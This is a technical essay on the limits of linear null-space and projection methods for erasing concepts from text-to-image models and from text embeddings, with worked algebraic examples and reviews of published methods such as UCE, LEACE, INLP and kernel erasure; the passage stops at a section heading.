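# Limits of linear null-space edits for entangled and abstract concepts in generative models

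## What a linear null-space edit does to a model

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion are trained on very large collections of captioned web images, so they can imitate living artists, draw recognisable celebrities and produce sexual or violent scenes. Concept erasure means changing such a model after training so that it no longer produces a given object, person, style or theme. One alternative is to retrain the model on cleaned data, but this is expensive, and *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) points out that removing one kind of content can expose another. Another is to filter the finished pictures, which is cheap, but anyone who has the code and the weights can disable the filter.

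Many erasure methods retrain part of the model. A smaller family specifies what a few weight matrices should output for the target concept (the one to erase) and for a list of other concepts, then solves for the new weights in one step, usually within seconds. The linear null-space edit, which belongs to this family, redirects the target to a harmless anchor concept, for instance a named celebrity to "person", while requiring that the outputs for a retained set of protected concepts do not change at all. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the technique to continual learning, where a network has to learn new tasks without losing old ones, and to AlphaEdit, which edits facts in language models. Researchers had also used null-space projection to erase attributes from text representations.

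When a linear null-space edit fails, or damages something it should have left alone, the usual explanation is that the concepts are "entangled". That word covers four different faults, only one of which involves nonlinear structure. Telling them apart requires some linear algebra, starting with which matrices the edit changes.

### From a prompt to a picture

The model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. It adds a second vector that marks the token's position and passes the sequence through a text encoder. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version that most erasure studies use, the encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder's self-attention layers mix information between tokens, so the output vector for "church" depends on the words before it. Each output vector is an embedding, here a list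 of 768 numbers.

The picture begins as random noise. An image network removes a little of the noise at every step, and text enters this network through its cross-attention layers. Each of these layers holds a key matrix $W_K$ and a value matrix $W_V$. From the embedding $e_t$ of token $t$ they compute a key $k_t = W_K e_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V e_t$. Every patch of the half-finished image supplies a query $q$, and the layer returns for that patch

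$$o=\sum_t \alpha_t v_t,\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_t/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_s \exp(q\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_k})},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The weights $\alpha_t$ add up to one. A patch whose query matches the key of "dog" draws mostly on the value of "dog", so keys largely settle where a word takes effect and values settle what it contributes there. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives both matrices a central part in aligning image with text, and Gandikota and colleagues edit both. Li and colleagues edit only the value matrices, on the ground that keys govern layout while values govern appearance.

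The step from an embedding to its key or value is a plain matrix multiplication, although the exponentials make the layer as a whole nonlinear. Closed-form editing depends on that linear step. If a new matrix sends the embedding of "church" to the old output for "temple", every later part of the network receives a temple's key and value wherever the prompt has that embedding. The same reasoning gives the guarantee for protected concepts. If an edit leaves the outputs for every token of a prompt unchanged, the model draws the same picture from the same starting noise.

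### The least-squares edit

Let $W$ be the old key or value matrix and $W'$ the new one. Let $c_i$ be the embeddings of the targets, $a_i$ the embeddings of their anchors, and $r_j$ the embeddings of the retained set. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, chooses $W'$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert W'c_i - Wa_i\rVert^2+\sum_j \lVert W'r_j - Wr_j\rVert^2 .$$

Its first sum measures how far each target still is from its anchor, its second how far each retained concept has drifted. Setting the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero and collecting terms gives the answer directly:

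$$W'=\Big(\sum_i Wa_ic_i^\top+\sum_j Wr_jr_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^\top+\sum_j r_jr_j^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The inverse exists only if the target and retained embeddings together span the embedding space, which they cannot do if there are fewer vectors than dimensions. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add one artificial retained vector along each coordinate axis, which amounts to adding an identity matrix inside the inverse. *Empty SPACE* (2026) writes this as a third term of the objective and notes that it also helps preservation. However, the term penalises change in every direction, including the directions in which the target has to move.

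What the edit does to the rest of the model is easier to see from the update $\Delta = W'-W$. For a single target $c$ with anchor $a$ it is

$$\Delta = W(a-c)\,c^\top N^{-1},\qquad N=cc^\top+\sum_j r_jr_j^\top+\lambda I,$$

with $\lambda$ the weight of the identity term. Apply this to any embedding $v$ whatsoever and the result is the fixed vector $W(a-c)$ times a number, $c^\top N^{-1}v$. So every concept that the edit disturbs moves along one line, the line from the target's old output to the anchor's. If the edit turns churches into temples, a disturbed castle shifts in the same direction as the church did, by more or by less.

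*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem. When the edit moves the target $c$, it moves a retained concept $p$ by $|c^\top N^{-1}p| / |c^\top N^{-1}c|$ times as much. A retained concept that aligns closely with the target, in the geometry that $N$ defines, must therefore move with it. The paper's statement omits the identity term, which makes the ratio zero for every listed concept unless the target is a linear combination of the listed concepts. The theorem applies fully when the target is such a combination or when the identity term is restored.

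Li and colleagues offer a proof that the damage UCE does to the retained set always exceeds some positive amount, but this is not true in general. If the target is orthogonal to all retained embeddings, $c^\top N^{-1}r_j$ is zero for each of them, even with the identity term included, and the retained set is not damaged. The claim is probably right in practice, because embeddings of real concepts from one text encoder are seldom orthogonal, and with many targets the small errors add up.

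### The null-space edit

The null-space edit replaces the second sum of the objective with a hard constraint. Put the retained embeddings side by side as the columns of a matrix $C$. The problem becomes

$$\min_\Delta \lVert (W+\Delta)c-Wa\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta C=0 .$$

Let $n$ be the embedding dimension and $r$ the rank of $C$, that is, the number of independent directions among the retained embeddings. Choose $n-r$ perpendicular unit vectors that are all orthogonal to every retained embedding and make them the columns of a matrix $U$. An update satisfies the constraint exactly when it has the form $\Delta = ZU^\top$ for some matrix $Z$: it first measures how much of its input lies along the columns of $U$ and ignores the rest. Now write $x=U^\top c$ for the part of the target that lies outside the retained span, and $b=W(a-c)$ for the output change that the erasure calls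 for. Zhang and colleagues derive the smallest update that does the job:

$$\Delta=\frac{b\,x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,U^\top .$$

Multiplying it by $c$ gives $b\,x^\top x/\lVert x\rVert^2=b$, so the target's output exactly equals the anchor's output. The division by $\lVert x\rVert^2$ requires $x\neq 0$, which is the method's central condition.

The proviso is needed for every admissible update, not just the one this formula gives. Suppose the target lies in the span of the retained set. Then $c=Cw$ for some list of coefficients $w$, and every admissible update $\Delta$ gives $\Delta c=\Delta Cw=0$, so the target's output cannot change, whatever anchor the engineer picks. The same algebra proves what Zhang and colleagues state as their preservation theorem, that the edit preserves the outputs for the retained embeddings and for every linear combination of them.

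An edit therefore has $n-r$ dimensions available. The engineer can freely choose anchors for several targets only if the parts of the target embeddings outside the retained span are linearly independent, so $n-r$ also caps the number of such targets. Since the embeddings of different concepts are rarely exact combinations of one another, each concept added to the retained list usually removes one dimension. Li and colleagues started from retained lists of 1,352 fictional characters and 1,734 artistic styles, with an embedding dimension of 768. Lists that long can span the whole space, in which case no exact null-space edit exists.

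The standard workaround is to treat directions that the retained embeddings barely use as if they were in the null space. Li and colleagues identify these directions by their small singular values in $CC^\top$, with a cut-off of 0.1 when they erase one or a few concepts and 0.0001 when they erase many. Zhang and colleagues bound the resulting damage. If the edit protects only the $k$ strongest directions of $C$, no retained output moves by more than $\lVert Z\rVert$ times the largest singular value of $C$ that the edit ignores. The edit therefore guarantees small damage rather than zero damage, and only while $\lVert Z\rVert$ is small.

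The other option is to shorten the list, which Li and colleagues also do. They first compute an update that erases the target without trying to preserve anything else, measure how far it moves each candidate for the retained set, and keep only the candidates that move more than average. They then add ten slightly perturbed copies of each remaining candidate, confining the noise to a direction that barely changes the output of $W$, so the copies widen the coverage while adding little to the rank. Finally, they keep the outputs for the start token and the empty prompt exactly fixed. The start token opens every prompt with the same embedding, and the sampler evaluates the empty prompt alongside the real one.

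### An example in two dimensions

A two-dimensional example can be worked by hand and shows most of what can go right and wrong. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that each output equals its input. The edit must preserve one embedding, $p=(1,0)$. The target is $c=(0.8,\,0.6)$ and the anchor is also $(1,0)$, so the edit should turn the target into the protected concept.

Only the second axis is orthogonal to $p$, hence $U$ is the vector $(0,1)$ and $x=0.6$. The output change required is $b=(1,0)-(0.8,\,0.6)=(0.2,\,-0.6)$, which has length 0.63. Dividing $b$ by 0.6 gives $(1/3,\,-1)$, and the update is

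$$\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1/3\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now let the model contain a third concept at $(0.6,\,0.8)$, a close neighbour of the target that nobody put on the list.

| Embedding | Role | Output after the edit | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | retained, and anchor | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | target | (1, 0) | 0.63 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | unlisted neighbour | (0.87, 0) | 0.84 |

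The edit erases the target perfectly and protects $p$ perfectly, but it moves the neighbour further than the target because the update responds only to the part of an embedding outside the retained span. The neighbour's component there is 0.8, and the target's is 0.6. In more dimensions, the neighbour can move slightly less, because the update depends on how much of the neighbour's outside part points along the target's outside part. A neighbour whose outside part is perpendicular to $x$ does not move.

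Adding the neighbour to the retained list does not fix the example. Two independent retained vectors span the plane, so the null space shrinks from $2-1$ dimensions to $2-2$, and the only permitted update is zero. In 768 dimensions there would normally be room for another retained vector, but each independent one still removes a dimension, so a long enough list leaves none.

UCE without its identity term would return the same matrix here. With the term at full weight ($\lambda=1$), the target moves by 0.26 instead of 0.63, so most of it remains. The neighbour moves by 0.27, and $p$, which was on the list, moves by 0.15. This term and any overlap between the real embeddings account for much of the practical difference between the two kinds of edit on a single target.

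The example also shows that a smaller outside part requires a larger update. The size of the update is $\lVert b\rVert/\lVert x\rVert$, so an output change of size 1 takes an update of size about 1.7 when $\lVert x\rVert=0.6$ and of size 10 when $\lVert x\rVert=0.1$. An update of size 10 changes the output for some unlisted embedding of length 1 by 10. Two methods limit the size of the update, but both can weaken the erasure. Zhang and colleagues can shorten $b$ by choosing the anchor as the projection of the target onto a "safe" subspace spanned by several harmless concepts, but an anchor very close to the target leaves the output close to what it was. Li and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the update. For a single target, this shrinks the move towards the anchor to a fraction $\lVert x\rVert^2/(1+\lVert x\rVert^2)$ of the full distance, which is 26 percent at $\lVert x\rVert=0.6$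 and 1 percent at 0.1. The exact fractions depend on the scale of the embeddings, and real ones are much longer than these, but in general, when the target and retained set nearly coincide, the engineer has to accept either a large update or an incomplete erasure.

The embedding $(-0.6,\,0.8)$ is orthogonal to the target, so the filter of Li and colleagues would score its disturbance as zero and drop it from the list. The null-space edit still moves it by 0.84, because the size of the change depends only on the second coordinate. Their ablation shows less collateral change with the filter than without it, so on average the score picks out the right concepts. But the score is still a heuristic, because it measures the effect of a different update from the one the model finally receives.

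### Four causes of failure

Linear overlap, the failure described by the span condition, occurs when the target embedding lies wholly or largely inside the span of the retained embeddings. It can be detected without generating images by comparing $\lVert x\rVert$ with the length of $c$. A value near zero does not imply that the model cannot tell the target from the retained concepts. For example, suppose the retained embeddings are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and the target is $(1,1)$. The coordinates sum to 1 for both retained concepts and 2 for the target, so a linear classifier with a threshold at 1.5 separates them without error. The null-space edit still cannot change the target, because the target is the sum of the two retained vectors. The edit requires more than separability, so its failure reveals less about the representation than a failure to separate the concepts would. Removing a name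 from the retained list, or protecting only the list's strongest directions, may be enough to make the edit work.

So far we have treated each concept as a single vector, but a real concept is a set of embeddings. "Church" has one embedding in "a photo of a church" and another in "a ruined church at night", and a name of several tokens has several embeddings in each prompt. For the condition to hold, every vector in the target's set needs a part outside the span of all the vectors in the retained sets. In practice, editing methods use only a sample of these embeddings. Li and colleagues aggregate a concept's tokens into one vector, while Gandikota and colleagues match the last token of the target to the last token of the anchor. The last token carries most of the meaning in "Van Gogh" but not in "golf ball". Zhang and colleagues observe that UCE's code replaces "ball" with "sphere" and leaves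 "golf" in place, so the model still draws golf balls.

A concept's embedding varies with context, which can spoil both halves of an edit. The target can survive in phrasings that the editor did not sample, and retained concepts can shift in phrasings where their embedding falls outside the protected span. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small losses that remain in their own experiments, despite the exact constraint, to this variation. They model the matrix's input as a content vector $c$ plus a positional vector $q$, so that $\Delta c=0$ still leaves $\Delta(c+q)=\Delta q$. This is a simplification, because the encoder adds positions at its input and the cross-attention layers receive only the output of many later nonlinear steps. The conclusion still holds, though, and self-attention between tokens makes the problem worse. In FLUX, a newer image model, they instead edit the embedding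 layer of the text encoder, where each token still has one fixed vector without position or context. The constraint therefore holds exactly for the listed tokens, but two concepts that share a token also share its vector, so no edit at that layer can treat the two uses differently.

The unlisted neighbour in the example had neither problem. Its embedding was constant, and the target was well clear of the span. It moved because the guarantee covers only listed concepts. Gandikota and colleagues measured the effect of such gaps by erasing ten artists while protecting lists of different lengths, then checking 100 artists who were on neither list. Longer lists meant less interference with these 100 artists, and with 500 or more protected artists there was almost none. But 500 embeddings can span up to 500 of the 768 dimensions, so filling the gaps increases linear overlap. Li and colleagues call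 this the dilemma of null-space editing and try to balance the two problems by filtering and padding the list. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman et al., 2026) responds to the same difficulty, that interventions are too coarse to separate a target from neighbours that share its visual structure, by changing the direction of erasure. The method identifies which components matter to the retained concepts and gives them less weight in what the edit removes.

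Of the four causes, only nonlinear entanglement is entanglement in the strict sense. It means that no linear function of the representation distinguishes two concepts, but some nonlinear function does. Suppose that, in the same plane, a target's embeddings all lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin and a retained concept's embeddings all lie on a circle of radius 2 around the origin. The length of a vector then always identifies its concept. But doubling a vector only doubles the output of a linear map, so an update that is zero on the outer circle is also zero on the inner one.

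Establishing this cause requires training a linear and a nonlinear classifier on the embeddings and finding that only the nonlinear one succeeds. Collateral change in the pictures is not enough, because the two-dimensional example produces plenty of it with nothing nonlinear involved. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* attributes the weaknesses of additive closed-form edits to "intrinsic geometric limitations", but that phrase describes linear overlap at least as well as it describes nonlinear structure. If two concepts are arranged like the circles, no choice of anchor will help, and neither will any pruning that keeps the neighbour protected. The edit then needs a gate, which is a nonlinear switch that applies the edit only when the input resembles the target.

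## Projecting a concept out of text representations

Erasing an attribute from text representations is simpler than redirecting a concept in an image model. The engineer alters the embedding of a word or text so that a classifier can no longer use it to predict an attribute such as the gender of the person described. There is no anchor and no image to judge afterwards. Success can therefore be defined exactly, and for linear classifiers a theorem establishes when an edit meets that definition.

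### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP). It starts from a set of embeddings labelled with the attribute and trains a linear classifier to predict the label. For an attribute with two values, that classifier is a single vector $w$, and it uses only the component of each embedding along $w$. The method subtracts this component from every embedding,

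$$x\;\mapsto\;x-\frac{w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

after which the classifier gives the same answer for every input. Other directions usually carry part of the same information, so the method trains a new classifier on the projected embeddings, removes its direction too, and goes on until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the commonest label. The directions come out perpendicular to one another, so all the rounds combine into one projection matrix $P$. With a two-valued attribute each round costs at most one dimension.

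The main test used GloVe, a collection of fixed word vectors. From the 150,000 most common words, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues took the 7,500 that lean most towards "he" and the 7,500 that lean most towards "she", measured along the difference between those two vectors, and added 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier told the male and female words apart perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3 percent after 35 rounds. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4 percent, whereas removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as "woman" minus "man", left it at 80.7 percent.

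They then trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer, on the vectors from which 35 rounds had removed gender, and it recovered gender with 85.0 percent accuracy. The original vectors encode gender linearly, since the labels came from a linear function of them, but they also encode it redundantly in other forms that survive when the linear one is removed. The network's accuracy therefore does not prove that gender is nonlinearly entangled in GloVe and out of reach of linear methods. Words' neighbourhoods also kept much of their gender pattern. The correlation between a profession's original lean towards one gender and the share of its nearest neighbours that leaned the same way was 0.852 before the projection and still 0.734 after it.

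Thirty-five rounds are also more than necessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed only the direction between the average male vector and the average female vector. This single projection gave about the same protection against linear classifiers as the 35 rounds and disturbed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

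### Why the class means decide

A theorem in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains this result. Let $x$ be an embedding and $z$ its class label. A linear classifier computes scores $b+Vx$, and a loss function $L$ measures how badly the scores fit the label. The theorem covers losses that are convex in the scores, including squared error and the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers. It states that all classes have the same mean embedding if and only if, for every such loss, no linear classifier achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.

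One half of the proof takes a single inequality. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the average score:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(b+Vx,\,i)\mid z=i\big]\;\ge\;L\big(b+V\,\mathbb{E}[x\mid z=i],\,i\big).$$

If every class has the same mean $\mu$, the right-hand side is the loss of the constant guess $b+V\mu$, so the classifier cannot beat that guess. Conversely, suppose no linear classifier has a lower cross-entropy loss than the best constant guess. Then $V=0$ minimizes the loss, so the gradient with respect to $V$ is zero there. The gradient for class $i$ is proportional to the difference between the mean of class $i$ and the mean of everything else, so these means must be equal.

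Erasing a concept linearly thus comes down to making the class means coincide. Write $\Sigma_{xz}$ for the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of the embedding and the labels. A transformation of the form $x\mapsto Mx+b$ equalises the means exactly when $M\Sigma_{xz}=0$. Many matrices satisfy this, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) picks the one that moves the embeddings least in mean squared distance:

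$$r(x)=x-A^{+}\,\Pi\,A\,(x-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $A$ rescales the space so that the embeddings vary equally in all directions, $\Pi$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the label after that rescaling, and the pseudoinverse $A^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With $k$ classes, the method removes at most $k-1$ dimensions.

The rescaling preserves information. Suppose the first coordinate and the label are independent and each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the second coordinate is their sum. An ordinary perpendicular projection sets the second coordinate to zero, which moves the points by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with the first. This hides the label just as well but moves the points by a mean squared distance of only 1, because it keeps the part of the second coordinate that is independent of the label.

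LEACE removes far fewer dimensions than INLP on real embeddings. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech labels from BERT, a language model with 768-dimensional embeddings. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict the labels better than by always guessing the most common one. When they erased gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies, logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance, while its accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

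### Four points that LEACE leaves alone

The theorem also shows the limits of linear erasure. Suppose four embeddings, $(1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, are equally likely, and the concept is the sign of the product of the two coordinates. This is the exclusive-or pattern, in which the label depends on whether the coordinates agree. The positive class, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the negative class, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, both have mean $(0,0)$. The embeddings therefore have zero covariance with the label, so LEACE returns every point unchanged, even though a quadratic classifier that computes $x_1x_2$ can predict the label perfectly.

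The theorem's guarantee covers convex losses, not accuracy, so popular summaries slightly overstate it when they claim that no linear classifier beats chance after LEACE. The rule "positive if $x_1+x_2>1$" is linear and classifies three of the four points correctly, against two for a constant guess. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, the score $x_1+x_2-1$ fits those three points exactly but gives $-3$ at $(-1,-1)$, where it should give $+1$. Its mean squared error is therefore 4, whereas a constant score of zero has a mean squared error of 1. *Null It Out* defines protection by accuracy, so by that definition these four points are not protected, even though they meet LEACE's criterion.

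A concept that linear classifiers cannot detect across a whole dataset can still be detectable within a subset. Among the points with $x_1=1$, the concept is the sign of $x_2$, which a linear classifier can detect. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues anticipated this problem, noting that a linear classifier may fail to detect gender across all biographies but succeed among those of nurses. In their biography experiments, they therefore trained each round's classifier on one randomly chosen profession.

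*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the exclusive-or to make the stronger point that even perfect erasure is perfect only relative to what the reader already knows. Suppose the engineer deletes $x_1$ and releases only $x_2$. By itself, $x_2$ is statistically independent of the concept, so no classifier of any kind can do better than guess. But someone who learns $x_1$ from another source can multiply the two numbers and recover the concept exactly.

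### What nonlinear classifiers recover

If the concept can be predicted from the product $x_1x_2$, an obvious remedy is to add the product as a third coordinate and erase linearly in the larger space. Kernel methods do this systematically. A kernel computes dot products between long lists of derived features, such as products and powers of the coordinates, without writing the lists out, so a linear method can operate on them. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) removed one direction from such a feature space, then trained a neural network to find vectors in the original space whose features matched the result.

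They tested the hypothesis that a single kernel captures gender completely, so that erasing with it would defeat every classifier. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel predicted gender with more than 99 percent accuracy, again from the GloVe vectors. When the classifier used the same kernel as the erasure, accuracy fell to between 49 and 75 percent, depending on the kernel. But a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 97 percent accuracy, whichever of the seven kernels or mixtures was used for erasure. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel reached 59 percent accuracy on average, while one with a differently tuned polynomial kernel reached 98 percent.

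Some of this recovery may come from the step back to ordinary vectors, which the network performs only approximately. Recovery also depends on how much is removed. A neural network classifier recovered 85 percent after INLP's 35 rounds, but 97 percent after the kernel method removed a single direction with a linear kernel. A classifier with a Gaussian kernel was at chance after INLP and at 96 percent after the kernel method. Each recovery figure therefore applies to a particular pairing of eraser and classifier, and one classifier's failure is weak evidence that another will fail.

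Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that linear erasure in a feature space protects only against classifiers that are linear in that space. A classifier that applies further nonlinear steps may still recover the concept. Their method, Obliviator, instead trains a series of encoders to reduce a measure of the overall statistical dependence between the embedding and the attribute. The measure sums the squared strengths of all the correlations between features of the two, and with suitable kernels it is zero only if they are independent. Other terms in the training objective reward the encoder for keeping useful information.

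They judged each method by how well the most accurate of several nonlinear classifiers could still predict the attribute. The data were BERT embeddings of biographies, where the attribute was gender, and of two sets of tweets, where it was race inferred from dialect. After BERT had been fine-tuned for the task, the best of the earlier methods still left the attribute predictable at 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. On unmodified BERT the gap was 8 to 12 points. Obliviator brought prediction close to chance on all three data sets, but it also reduced task accuracy, by amounts that varied a good deal. It lost more accuracy without task labels, and more still when the attribute and the task were closely linked in the sample. On biographies embedded by DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, with task labels available, it lost little accuracy.

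These results are the best evidence that nonlinear erasure can work in practice, but they do not guarantee that it will work against every classifier. Independence would follow if the measure were exactly zero for the true distribution, but training only reduces an estimate from a finite sample. *MANCE* (2026) points out that Obliviator may also return vectors with a different number of dimensions, which the next layer of the original model could not accept. MANCE restricts any erasure method's changes to the region where natural embeddings lie, which made the edits more precise in its experiments.

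*Shielded Representations* (2023), by Iskander and colleagues, keeps the loop of INLP but replaces the linear classifier with a neural one, and moves each embedding along the classifier's gradient to its decision boundary. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) returns to projections, and chooses them by matching the whole distributions of the classes instead of their means. It warns that a nonlinear eraser can damage unrelated information, and calls nonlinear erasure "largely an open problem". *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) claims that an encoder's output is protected against nonlinear classifiers if it is independent of the concept and a decoder can rebuild the original embedding from that output plus the concept's value. Giving the decoder a different value also changes the concept, which makes this method the most similar to redirecting a target to an anchor. However,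 the proof assumes independence, which training still has to achieve.

### How much perfect erasure can keep

Setting every embedding to zero erases a concept perfectly but also destroys all other information, so erasure methods should be judged by how much they preserve. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the most information an embedding can retain under perfect erasure and the conditions that make such erasure possible. Its method assumes that embeddings take finitely many values with known probabilities, which are hard to estimate from small samples. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that preventing every nonlinear classifier from recovering a concept, without destroying the embedding, is computationally intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an embedding could hold the concept in encrypted form, and an erasure method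 would have to break the encryption to find it.

Even linear methods face a different limit whenever the concept to be erased is correlated with something worth keeping. He and colleagues illustrate this with 19,237 chest X-rays, where the useful label is a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute is a chest tube, the usual treatment. About 88 percent of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, against 11 percent of those without. An ideal diagnostic score would average 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for the rest, with or without a tube, so it would average 0.88 among images with a tube and 0.11 among the others. Linear erasure of the tube requires those two averages to be equal. The score must therefore either lose its diagnostic value or differ by tube status among patients with the same diagnosis, which reveals information about the tube within each diagnosis.

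He and colleagues prove this for any correlated pair of two-valued labels. They also prove the corresponding result for full statistical independence, so more powerful erasers have the same limit. Their alternative equalises the means within each diagnosis and leaves in whatever information the diagnosis itself gives about tubes. The results on the biographies are consistent with the theorem. LEACE cut the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their true profession from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings.

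### Do large models store concepts linearly?

The exclusive-or would matter little in practice if large models stored every concept linearly. Park, Choe and Veitch made this idea of linear storage precise in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They call a two-valued concept linear if changing its value, as from "king" to "queen", shifts the representation in the same direction for every such pair of words. They found such directions for most of the concepts they tested in LLaMA-2, and linked them both to detecting a concept in the representation and to steering the model with it.

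Erasing a concept can show whether it has a causal role in a model's predictions, beyond being readable by a classifier. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove part-of-speech information from the input of every layer in several language models. The prediction loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions left it unchanged. These models evidently use linear information about parts of speech, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. In Pythia 12B the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte, which is worse than the 2.66 of a baseline that ignores context and predicts each token by its overall frequency. Losing part-of-speech information alone should not make a model worse than that baseline, so part of the rise probably comes from unintended damage to the model.

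The best-known counterexample comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), who found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. They could change a model's answer to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday by altering the position on the circle. They later changed their paper's title from *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The change reflects a reply by Chris Olah of Anthropic, among others, who argued in 2024 that a representation is linear if its features add up and scale, which two-dimensional features can also do.

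The reply is largely right for erasure. The seven days are at different points on the circle, so their class means differ and together span its plane. LEACE applied to the seven labels removes that plane and the circle with it. Erasure can fail when a label alternates around the circle. If the twelve months were evenly spaced, the odd-numbered and even-numbered months would both average to the centre, and LEACE would leave that distinction untouched. Exclusive-or labels alternate in the same way around four points.

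Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found a clearer exception to linearity in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. Some of these networks encoded an item's position in the sequence by the length of a vector rather than its direction, much like two concepts on concentric circles. Nobody has shown that large language models use such codes for the kinds of concepts people want to erase. The GloVe and BERT results suggest that a concept more typically has a strong linear component and weaker nonlinear traces that a nonlinear classifier can still use.

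### From projections to weight edits

Applying a projection $P$ before a weight matrix $W$ is equivalent to editing the weights, because $W(Px)=(WP)x$. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues use this identity to see which words' weights their method changes. The equivalent update is $\Delta=W(P-I)$, where $P$ projects onto the null space of the classifiers that detect the target. Every input loses its component along the removed directions, including inputs the engineer wanted to protect. The null-space edit instead requires the update to vanish on the retained set, and its purpose is to redirect the target, not to hide it from classifiers.

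Because the two operations have different aims, the exclusive-or does not defeat a weight edit in the way it defeats LEACE. Let $W$ be the identity, let the retained concept consist of $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, and let the target consist of $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The update

$$\Delta=-\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

leaves both retained points where they were and sends both target points to the origin. It works because the retained points lie on a single line through the origin, which leaves a dimension free. The only shared output available is zero, since a linear map sends opposite inputs to opposite outputs, so an engineer who wanted some other anchor would fail. As with the separable but uneditable target in the previous section, the span condition decides whether the edit can act, and the success or failure of a linear classifier does not.

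The equal-means theorem also applies to edits fitted on averages. Suppose an engineer averages the embeddings of a target over many prompts, does the same for the anchor, redirects the target's average to the anchor's and protects the anchor's average. The edited layer's outputs for target and anchor prompts then have the same mean, so by the theorem a linear classifier with a convex loss can do no better than guessing at telling them apart. The individual outputs still scatter around that mean in different ways, and any later nonlinear layer can respond to those differences. *Null It Out* avoids this problem in its biography classifier by projecting just before the final linear layer. In an image model, many nonlinear layers follow the edited matrices.

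## Erasing single objects from image models

Erasing objects is a convenient way to test weight edits in an image model, because an ordinary image classifier can check whether a church or a golf ball still appears. The classifier runs on the finished image, so the test includes the effects of all the nonlinear layers after the edited matrices. Zhang and colleagues used this test on double projection, their version of the null-space edit.

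### Choosing the anchor by projection

The null-space update is the second of the two projections. The first, which is optional, supplies the anchor: the point nearest to the target in the span of several "safe" concepts. If the safe embeddings are the columns of a matrix $S$, this point is

$$a=S(S^\top S)^{+}S^\top c,$$

where the pseudoinverse, marked $+$, allows for safe concepts that are linearly dependent. Zhang and colleagues describe the two steps as an approximation to a harder problem, in which one would optimise the anchor and the new weights together.

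Suppose the safe concepts span exactly the same space as the retained set. The difference $c-a$ is then the part of the target that lies outside that span. With $u$ as the unit vector along this part, the update simplifies to

$$\Delta=-W\,uu^\top .$$

This edit deletes one direction from every input, as a single round of INLP does. The change to $W$ is never larger than $W$, however much the target overlaps with the retained set. But the target moves only in proportion to the part of it that lies outside the span of the retained set, so a target with heavy overlap hardly changes.

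With a single safe concept, the formula would return a multiple of that concept's embedding. Zhang and colleagues instead use the embedding itself, so their method and UCE have the same anchor. Their main experiments all use single anchors, so the results below measure the effect of the null-space constraint, not of the projected anchor.

A wider safe subspace was tested once, when erasing "church" from FLUX. With "factory" as the only anchor, the classifier still recognised a church in 12 percent of the pictures. With both "tower" and "factory" as anchors, this fell to 3 percent, and the loss on other classes fell from 0.3 to 0.1 points. The combined anchor is at least as close to "church" as "factory" is, because it is the nearest point in a plane that contains "factory". Moving the concept a shorter distance therefore erased it more thoroughly, at least for this object, so the distance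 between target and anchor is a poor guide to how well an erasure will work.

### Ten objects in Stable Diffusion

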